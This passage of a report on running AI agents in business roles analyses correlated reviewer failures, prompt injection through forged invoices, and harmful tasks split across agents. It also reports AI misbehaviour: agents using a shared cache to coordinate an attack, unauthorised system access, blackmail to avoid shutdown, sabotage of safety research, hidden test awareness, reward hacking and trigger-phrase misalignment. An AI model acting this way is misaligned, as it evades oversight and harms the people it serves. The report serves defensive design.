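Some of the overlap arose because the second agent worked from the first one's output. Mistral Small's failure rate in second place fell from 37.2 to 5.9 per cent when the first agent was Grok 4.5, which failed on only 1.7 per cent of missions. But shared output can't explain most of the overlap. When the agents received the mission separately and never saw each other's work, two instances of one model still both failed on about 83 per cent of the missions where either failed. When a different model replaced one of the two, the figure was 62 to 64 per cent.

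Suppose the bookkeeper makes an error on 10 per cent of large invoices and the reviewer, working alone, would fail on 10 per cent too. If p is that rate and J is the share of failures that overlap, both fail on a share

x = 2pJ / (1 + J)

of all invoices. For 1,000 invoices, with 100 errors by the bookkeeper, this gives:

| Overlap J | Errors that both miss | Errors the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
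| 5.3% (independent failures) | 10 | 90 |
| 63% | 77 | 23 |
| 83% | 91 | 9 |
| 90% | 95 | 5 |

A firm that assumed its agents failed independently would expect 1 per cent of its large payments to go wrong, but with 90 per cent overlap about 9.5 per cent would. The failures of agents that fail less often than those in the experiment would probably overlap somewhat less. If the experiment's odds ratio of 784 held instead of the 90 per cent overlap, the figure would be 9.0 per cent, which is hardly better.

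In the experiment, unlike in a review, neither agent approved or rejected the other's work. If the bookkeeper misreads an amount as €2,950 and the reviewer misreads it as €2,590, their disagreement alone would stop the payment. The error gets through when both reach the same wrong answer, or when the reviewer accepts the bookkeeper's figure without working it out.

The firm can measure the overlap by planting errors in test invoices and counting how many get past both roles. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against multiplying the agents' separate success rates. If two agents each miss 10 per cent of errors, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. Joint measurements narrow that range. In a test of four agents on one model, all four succeeded on 53.3 per cent of 717 missions. From the success rates of single agents and pairs, the researchers could guarantee a joint success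 rate of only 24.6 per cent, but adding the rates for groups of three raised this to 41.2 per cent. The guarantee no longer holds once the provider updates the model. If the tests reveal an error that comes from the weights, the firm may have to suspend the model in every role, since another reviewer running on the same model would miss it too.

### How much another model adds

Different models often agree on wrong answers as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On questions that several got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority outvoted it on many of them.

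Shared error varies so much with the task that the firm can't take its own figure from either of two 2026 studies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because any sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found a correlation of only 0.25 among 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true.

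Even a checker with a different design may repeat the errors of the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, which returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The language models repeated 96.0 per cent of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may reflect unstated habits of the people whose marks were treated as correct, since almost all the models gave lower marks than those people did.

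Those studies had models judge the same material separately. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the pieces in fresh sessions.

Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7 per cent), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7 per cent). The mixed pair may have found more because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer rather than because the pair used two models. On the 29 pieces where every session worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that was not significant.

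There are reasons to treat the larger gap with care:

- Song repeated each kind of review three times. The mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 per cent of the errors and the pairs of Claude reviews between 30.0 and 42.7 per cent, so both headline figures come from the top of their range.
- Software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords. In the run behind the headline figures, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the software may have missed some correct findings.
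- The records of Claude's reviews include no raw output, so Song could not verify them.

The results also depended on the choice of second model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session. Claude scored best on code, while the other models scored better on the tutorials. Even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

### When a model judges its own work

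A reviewer on the same model may also rate the bookkeeper's work too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

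All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about as large when the researchers removed the marking criteria, and it shrank by only 0.09 places when they revealed which model wrote each answer. The models therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or the way it argues, rather than to knowing that they wrote it.

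However, a reviewer approves or rejects one payment at a time instead of ranking eight against each other, so its task is closer to giving each answer a score. The scoring results were mixed. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 points less. The scores are harder to interpret because some models mark more strictly in general.

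Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so the results show that each model ranks its own work differently from how the other models rank it, but not which ranking is right. A payment proposal that contains only a payee, an amount and an invoice number also has little style for a model to favour. The risk is greater if the bookkeeper adds a paragraph explaining why the firm should pay. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, agents at later stages could see the conclusions of earlier agents and only confirmed them.

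### One document that misleads both roles

Suppose a forged invoice for €2,900 arrives in a listed supplier's name, with a note that the supplier has changed its bank account. The bookkeeper accepts it and proposes the payment. The firm's role table lets the reviewer read only the proposed payment and the invoice behind it, so all the reviewer's evidence comes from the forger or from an agent the forger has fooled.

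A fresh context gives little protection here, because the reviewer has to read the same invoice, and the same weights will probably react to it in much the same way.

A different model might not make the same mistake. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, described earlier, some models obeyed planted instructions every time and others never did. But resisting planted instructions is different from catching false facts, and a model that ignores an instruction in an invoice may still accept a false but plausible bank account number.

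*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) considers almost this case, with three strong models that all read the same invoice email. Borrowing from distributed computing, it focuses on which checks can fail together rather than how many there are. Accountants dealt with shared failures long ago by making checks depend on separate records. They keep a master file of suppliers, verify any change of bank details through another channel, and compare each invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. The paper finds that published designs for AI monitors rarely follow this principle.

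*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about code. A reviewer from another company's model family shares fewer errors with the author, but it needs an outside specification to tell what the code was meant to do. For the firm, that specification is the purchase order. Giving the reviewer access to orders and delivery records would probably protect better against forged invoices than changing its model, because the forger would then have to falsify those records too.

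### When no role sees the whole task

Splitting work between roles can also weaken a check by hiding what the work is for. Suppose an employee wants the firm to pay a friend for goods nobody ordered. If the employee has one agent add the friend to the supplier list and another pay the friend's invoice, each step looks ordinary by itself.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested how such splitting affects the way agents handle harmful requests from a malicious user. The researchers gave 100 harmful web-browsing tasks to agents running on GPT-4o, an older model, and changed only how the agents divided the work. In the split versions, a planner divided the task among specialists, each limited to certain actions, such as filling in forms or clicking.

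| Arrangement | Refused at the planning stage | Refused later | Harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 1% | 10% |
| Planner and one executor | 94% | 0% | 5% |
| Planner and two specialists | 40% | 2% | 38% |
| Planner and three specialists | 43% | 5% | 27% |
| Planner and four specialists | 45% | 2% | 31% |

The specialists also did slightly better than the single agent on harmless tasks, so the more dangerous design would have scored higher on an ordinary performance test.

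Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to splitting, which spreads a harmful purpose across agents until no single agent detects it. This explains why the specialists rarely refused, but it doesn't fully explain the results in the table, because the biggest change came at the planning stage, where the planner still had the whole request. The planner seems to have become less cautious when its job was to hand out steps, so the firm shouldn't assume that an orchestrator will catch a bad request just because it can read all of it.

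The results varied with the model and the kind of work. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browsing tasks in any arrangement, while Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9 to 40 per cent with two specialists. On harmful coding tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 9.4 per cent for one agent to between 17.5 and 25.6 per cent with specialists. Agents after the planner refused about a third of these coding tasks, so a later role can sometimes stop what an earlier one let through. The completion rate was highest, at 42.5 per cent, when specialists passed the code from one to the next in a fixed order.

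Letting all the agents read the complete history of the work did not reliably help. In a system with a planner and four specialists, the completion rate hardly changed for browsing tasks (31 and 33 per cent) and rose from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent for code. The researchers did not test a dedicated reviewer that can block an action, as the firm's can.

To recognise the employee's scheme, the reviewer needs facts such as who asked for the payment and that the same person had the supplier added that morning. But the more it reads of the bookkeeper's context, the more it is exposed to whatever misled the bookkeeper. The firm can limit that exposure by giving the reviewer the request and the supplier's history from the firm's own logs, without the bookkeeper's account of them.

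### Whether copies would act together

A person who wants an accomplice has to find and persuade one, but two instances of one model might cooperate without persuasion if each could predict what the other would do. None of the studies covered here tested whether a model in one role would knowingly approve a copy's improper payment, but several measured abilities or tendencies that such cooperation would draw on.

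In tacit coordination, players who can't communicate try to make the same choice. For example, if two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham on questions of this kind. The models often matched each other at least as well as people did, and models from the same family agreed more.

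This convergence looks more like shared habit than strategy. The models' advantage over people was largest when the instructions only asked them to pick an answer, with no mention of matching anyone. It narrowed when the instructions asked them to coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people did clearly better. Longer reasoning didn't help. For the firm, the convergence is closer to the problem of shared mistakes than to a conspiracy.

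The evidence on deliberate coordination is less settled. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that independently developed agents struggled to coordinate even in very simple games, mainly because they understood the problem poorly and reasoned badly about their partner's beliefs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), agents did much better when they could write their strategy as a program and improve it by playing against themselves. They achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners in two cooperative games. An agent may therefore find it harder to coordinate with a reviewer on another model, but the firm can't count on that lasting.

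Agents can also coordinate through something they share. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes. Two agents each had half of a calculation and couldn't finish without the other's result. Their instructions described the store as part of their own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

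In two separately built versions of the experiment, both agents reached the right answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs when they shared a store, and in none when each had a private one. Whether the agents read each other's notes depended on small details. GPT-6 Astra's agents did so in all 50 runs when their instructions included "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only one of 50 without that line. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents never did.

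These agents broke no rule. They were trying to finish their task and may have mistaken the notes for their own. The researchers did not measure whether any agent wrote a note for another agent to read. They also describe a much more extreme case from July 2026, in which agents in OpenAI test environments that should have been isolated from each other used a shared software cache as a message board. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

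Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any shared storage as a communication channel, and so separating it and logging its use. The firm can give the bookkeeper and the reviewer separate notes and caches. It can't close every channel, because the reviewer has to read the proposals, but it can limit a proposal to fixed fields with no free text.

Whether an instance would want to help a copy is a further question. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. The models said yes in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues containing a particular description of what "I" means. Versions trained to identify with their weights said yes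 in 70 per cent of responses, those trained to identify with their preferences in 83 per cent, and those trained to identify with a single running process in none.

The training dialogues contained no preferences or instructions about how to act, but they also changed some of the models' choices. Versions that identified with their weights agreed to be shut down and replaced by an identical copy in 74 per cent of responses, up from 47 per cent before training. Hao and Ho did not test whether such a model would approve a copy's work or break a rule for the copy. But their results suggest that a model's attitude to its copies depends on training that a firm renting the model can neither see nor control.

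### How independent each kind of check is

The firm can have a proposed payment checked in five ways, listed here from the least independent of the bookkeeper to the most.

| Check | What it doesn't share with the bookkeeper | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | Nothing | Repeats the mistake or defends it |
| Same model, fresh context | Earlier documents and reasoning | Same weights, so similar errors |
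| Another model | The weights as well | Many errors in common, and often the same documents |
| Fixed code using the firm's own records | Any model's judgement, and the supplier's text | Covers only what somebody wrote as a rule |
| A person | The limits of the rules and of the firm's computers | May approve without looking |

A fresh context alone does little to help a model catch honest mistakes. Song scored reviews from 0 to 100, based on the planted errors they found and the false alarms they raised. Claude scored 27.1 when it reviewed its work in the session that produced it and 28.6 in a fresh session, but the difference was not significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7, significantly lower than the review in a fresh session. A fresh context helps more against a misleading document, provided the reviewer of the payment doesn't also receive the document.

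Moving to fixed code is the largest step in the ranking, because it removes the shared cause of error instead of reducing it. A program that compares the account number on an invoice with the one in the supplier file isn't affected by persuasive wording in the invoice. Like the gate in Jing's design, it gives the same answer whichever model made the proposal. But it can't detect a problem that nobody foresaw, and it relies on the records being right. If an agent has already written the forger's account number into the supplier file, the forged invoice will pass the check.

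A person can look beyond the records by phoning the supplier or walking to the warehouse. That independence is lost if the person reads only the bookkeeper's summary, or has so many proposals to approve that they stop reading them.

A more independent checker isn't always a better one. Ministral 8B was more independent of Mistral Small than a second copy of Mistral Small would have been, but it failed more of the missions that the first copy had failed. A strong model checking a complicated invoice in a fresh context may find more errors than a weak model from another company.

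The firm can therefore use the checks for different jobs. Code would compare every payment with the order, the delivery record and the supplier file, and refuse any that didn't match. A capable second model would examine questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether the invoice describes the goods the firm ordered. A person would confirm new bank details by phoning a number the firm already had, and decide on any payments where the other checks disagreed.

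## Decisions that belong to the model rather than the role

The firm can give the inbox assistant fewer permissions than the bookkeeper, but both have the same knowledge and abilities because they run on the same model weights. If the model can find security flaws in software, it can do so in any role.

Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to training by the companies that build the models. The firm can therefore get a far more capable agent when the model changes, even if its prompts, tools and role table stay the same. Some of the new abilities may surprise even the developer. Anthropic didn't specifically train its Claude models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but the strongest of them did this better than specialised protein models.

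### The case for restricting a model everywhere

Role permissions prevent harm by blocking actions, but some harm involves no action that an enforcement point could block. Suppose an employee asks the inbox assistant how to break into a hospital's network. Writing text is the assistant's job, so it can answer using only its rights to read mail and save drafts. The employee can then copy the draft and use it elsewhere.

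Whoever deploys a model also writes its role table. A criminal can rent the same model, call the role "security tester" and give it every tool available. The victims have no say in those permissions, so only the provider can set a limit that protects them.

A skilled model may also be able to gain access beyond what its role allows, because the enforcement point and the systems behind it are software that it could break into. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. A role table depends on each instance being able to use only the access it was given, and that becomes less safe to assume as models get better at breaking into systems.

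The main objection is that the same skills are useful for defence. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the hospital, so withholding it from everyone deprives the hospital of that help.

### One set of weights under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". The arrangement continued with version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as the same underlying model.

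They differ in the software around the weights. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request, for example about hacking or biology, it stops Fable from responding, and in most applications a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. With the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tests. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

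Organisations can apply for weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, which since October 2026 have covered recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
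| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Some uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden in every tier.

Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, access can again depend on role. The customer's administrator assigns the tier to a role on an enterprise plan or, on the developer platform, to a workspace, which is a separate area with its own members. Anthropic advises customers not to grant the tier to people who don't do security work. If the firm had a security team, it could get access for that team and leave the inbox assistant with the ordinary safeguards.

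This example supports one part of the case for model-level limits. Anthropic decides for the whole model which abilities are dangerous, and a customer can't override that decision by writing a generous role table. In effect, the provider adds a term to the intersection rule:

effective permissions = provider's limits ∩ role ∩ user ∩ task

But the example doesn't show that everyone who uses the same weights needs the same limits. The limits the provider sets vary with the customer and the purpose. At launch, Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep those for hacking. In August it made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, a security product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

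Such limits also block harmless work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. On a related science benchmark, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points between the November versions.

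A different approach would put the limit inside the network. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes research on confining knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses to separate modules that an operator can switch on or off. If this worked reliably at full scale, two roles could use the same trained model without sharing all its knowledge. The operator would still have to know in advance which knowledge was dangerous and decide which modules each role needs.

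### When another model takes over a role

The bookkeeper keeps the same rights when the firm upgrades the model or switches to a cheaper one, even though the firm granted those rights after testing the old model. The payment system won't detect the change because the role's credential doesn't identify the model using it.

An upgraded model can be better overall but worse at a particular job. According to the Anthropic system card, version 5 was the most capable model the company had trained and had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the system prompt of its own chat product. A company building a different product on the model would need to make its own correction.

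Switching to a cheaper model may add risk, since low-cost models were far more likely to obey planted instructions in Mellafe Zuvic's tests. A firm that moved its AI bookkeeper to one of them would save money on every invoice but rely much more on its enforcement point.

The model can also change in the middle of a job. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most Claude applications, requests flagged by the hacking safeguards go to Opus 4.8 and those flagged by the biology safeguards go to Opus 5. Developers who connect to the model directly have to set up the fallback themselves. If a bookkeeper with this setup read a laboratory supplier's invoice and a classifier flagged it, another model could finish the task with the bookkeeper's credential. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1 ran on the fallback model, so a firm that tested only the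 main model would have missed the weaker one.

One remedy is to bind the role's rights to the combination the firm tested. The firm would record:

- the exact version of the model and of any fallback;
- the provider's safeguards at the time;
- the system prompt, the tools and the version of the harness; and
- the date and results of the tests.

If any of these changed, the role would lose its riskier rights until the firm had tested the new combination. For example, the bookkeeper might still read invoices and propose payments, but a person would have to approve every payment.

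A firm using a model can't rely on the version name alone to decide when to retest it. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic announced a change to its safeguards against helping rival AI developers. At the end of June, it added a new hacking classifier, which also flagged more harmless programming requests. Neither change altered the model's name or weights. The firm would therefore need to repeat a short set of tests regularly, even when the provider hadn't announced a new version.

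For a full re-test, the firm could give the old and new models the same past invoices in a copy of its payment system with no access to real money. Some invoices would contain wrong amounts or planted instructions. The firm would count forbidden attempts as well as completed payments, because the enforcement point would otherwise hide a model's repeated attempts to exceed its role. It would also test the bookkeeper and reviewer together, since a new model may change which errors both of them miss. If the results were good, the new model's limit could start at €200 per invoice and rise to €2,000 after some weeks of normal work.

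Rare failures require many tests. If a model attempts a forbidden payment with probability p on each independent task, the chance of no attempts in n tasks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a small p, this falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So if the firm tests 300 invoices and finds no forbidden attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, the firm would need about 3,000 clean tests.

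### What good conduct in one role shows about another

That calculation applies only to tasks like those in the test. We can learn little from three thousand clean invoices about how the same model would answer customers or manage a server. Reid and colleagues call the abilities of language-model agents "jagged", meaning strong in some fields and weak in others. They also note that small changes in a prompt's wording can affect results, and a new role changes the whole prompt.

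Good conduct might transfer better than skill if training gave a model general values instead of habits for particular situations. Anthropic has tested how far this happens, following earlier research in which models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent such actions without just training on the test scenarios.

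One method trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested them in a different role, as agents facing such dilemmas themselves. The training reduced their misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should act and why.

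Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A customer who knew only the score couldn't have told whether the improvement would carry over to other roles.

Outsiders also find this hard to judge because what a model does in an unfamiliar role can depend on a stage of training that its customers never see. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a description of how the models should behave, then gave them the usual training in good conduct. Two models could receive identical training in that last stage and still adopt different values, depending on which description the earlier documents discussed.

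Kutasov and colleagues showed that conduct can carry over from one role to another, but Anthropic doesn't consider the general problem solved. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the internal workings of the company's models, so its judgement rests on much better access than any customer has.

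Tests are also less reliable if the model recognises them, because it may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary work. The Anthropic system card reports that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated, and didn't always mention it in its written reasoning. The firm can reduce this risk by testing with real past invoices and the normal harness, but the model may still have other clues that it is being tested.

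### How training for one job can affect the others

Fine-tuning a model for one role can also change how it behaves in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave no such answers.

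The apparent purpose of the code made a difference. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model wrote the same code but didn't become hostile elsewhere. This suggests that the model learned both how to write insecure code and something about the kind of assistant it was supposed to be.

Another version of the experiment is more worrying for anyone who tests roles separately. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. A phrase that appeared only in the bookkeeper's prompt could have the same effect, and tests of the inbox assistant wouldn't reveal it.

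In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect by training models on ordinary text that gave bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of these models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in much smaller models, including one with only half a billion weights.

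These researchers deliberately chose harmful training data. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage AI safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either.

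The researchers then gave the model standard safety training based on chat conversations. It behaved well in tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave as an agent. At the firm, an inbox assistant that only talks could similarly pass every test while the bookkeeper running on the same weights remained unsafe.

There are partial remedies. In the same study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the harmful behaviour elsewhere, though the model still cheated. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could restore a model that narrow fine-tuning had damaged.

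None of these studies used accounting records, and most fine-tuning doesn't make a model hostile. But if the firm fine-tuned its model on ten years of payments, including many where staff had skipped an approval, the model might learn that rules are optional. The firm should use the fine-tuned version only in the bookkeeper role at first, and test it separately for each other role before using it there. It should also test the bookkeeper on unusual requests, because a good score on routine invoices wouldn't rule out this kind of change.

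### Withdrawing a model from every role

If someone steals a role's credential, the firm can suspend only that role's identity. But a flaw in the model's weights may affect every role the model fills, so the firm should suspend the model everywhere until it knows which roles are affected.

In June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

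The order concerned a group of people, but Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone to comply. A system can restrict certain users only if it can identify them, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

The government ordered Fable's withdrawal after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards that made it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. This weakens the case for withdrawing Fable, since the ability remained available elsewhere, but not the case for withdrawing a model whose dangerous ability is unique or one that acts unreliably in its users' own systems. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

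Customers had no time to prepare. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its writer's software project stopped at once and that the older Opus models were much less accurate at the work. A firm in that position may be tempted to give an untested substitute model the role's full permissions.

To respond quickly, the firm needs a register that lists its roles by model version. Suppose it has moved two of its roles to version 5 of its model but still runs the reviewer on version 4:

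| Role | Model in use | Tested substitute | If version 5 has a flaw | If version 4 has a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox assistant | Version 5 | Version 4 | Switch to version 4 | Continue, but remove the substitute |
| Bookkeeper | Version 5 | None | Stop, and have staff pay invoices | Continue |
| Reviewer | Version 4 | Another company's model | Continue | Switch to the other company's model |

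The table assumes the flaw affects only one version. Related versions often share training data and methods, so the firm should check version 4 for the same flaw before relying on it.

The register also has to cover less visible uses of the model, such as helpers that an agent starts, fine-tuned copies, and suppliers' products that run on it. The firm can enforce a suspension by sending all its own model requests through one gateway that can block a version by name. It would have to ask its suppliers to do the same with their requests.

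Not every flaw justifies stopping everything. In response to the June events, Anthropic proposed rating a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The firm would also ask how much the flaw matters in each of its own roles. A weakness to planted instructions is urgent for a bookkeeping agent that reads outsiders' invoices, but much less so for an agent that reads only the firm's own records.

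### The EU AI Act's two levels

European law also separates the model from its uses. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places some duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and work inside many products. It places other duties on those who provide or use an AI system, and these depend largely on the system's intended purpose.

| | General-purpose model | High-risk AI system |
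|---|---|---|
| What brings the duties into force | The model's general abilities | The purpose of the system, such as recruitment or judging a person's creditworthiness |
| Who has them | The model's provider | The system's provider and the organisation that uses it |
| Main duties | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Manage risks, keep logs, provide human oversight, test accuracy and security |

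The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models because these models may pose what it calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whatever roles the provider's customers create, which is consistent with the argument for model-level limits. For Claude models, they fall on Anthropic Ireland, which the Anthropic system card names as the provider in the European Economic Area.

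Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes. But if the firm had its inbox assistant sort job applications, that use would normally count as high-risk, even with the same model. Under Article 25, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can legally become its provider, which brings heavier duties. Reusing an agent can therefore change the firm's legal position as well as the agent's permissions.

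Replacing the model can have legal consequences too. The provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again if a change that the original assessment didn't foresee affects whether the system meets the rules. Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than a firm would need to adapt a model to its invoices.

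The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider for refusing. Most of the high-risk duties were also due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for purposes such as recruitment. A firm that plans to use an agent for such a purpose needs to check which date now applies.
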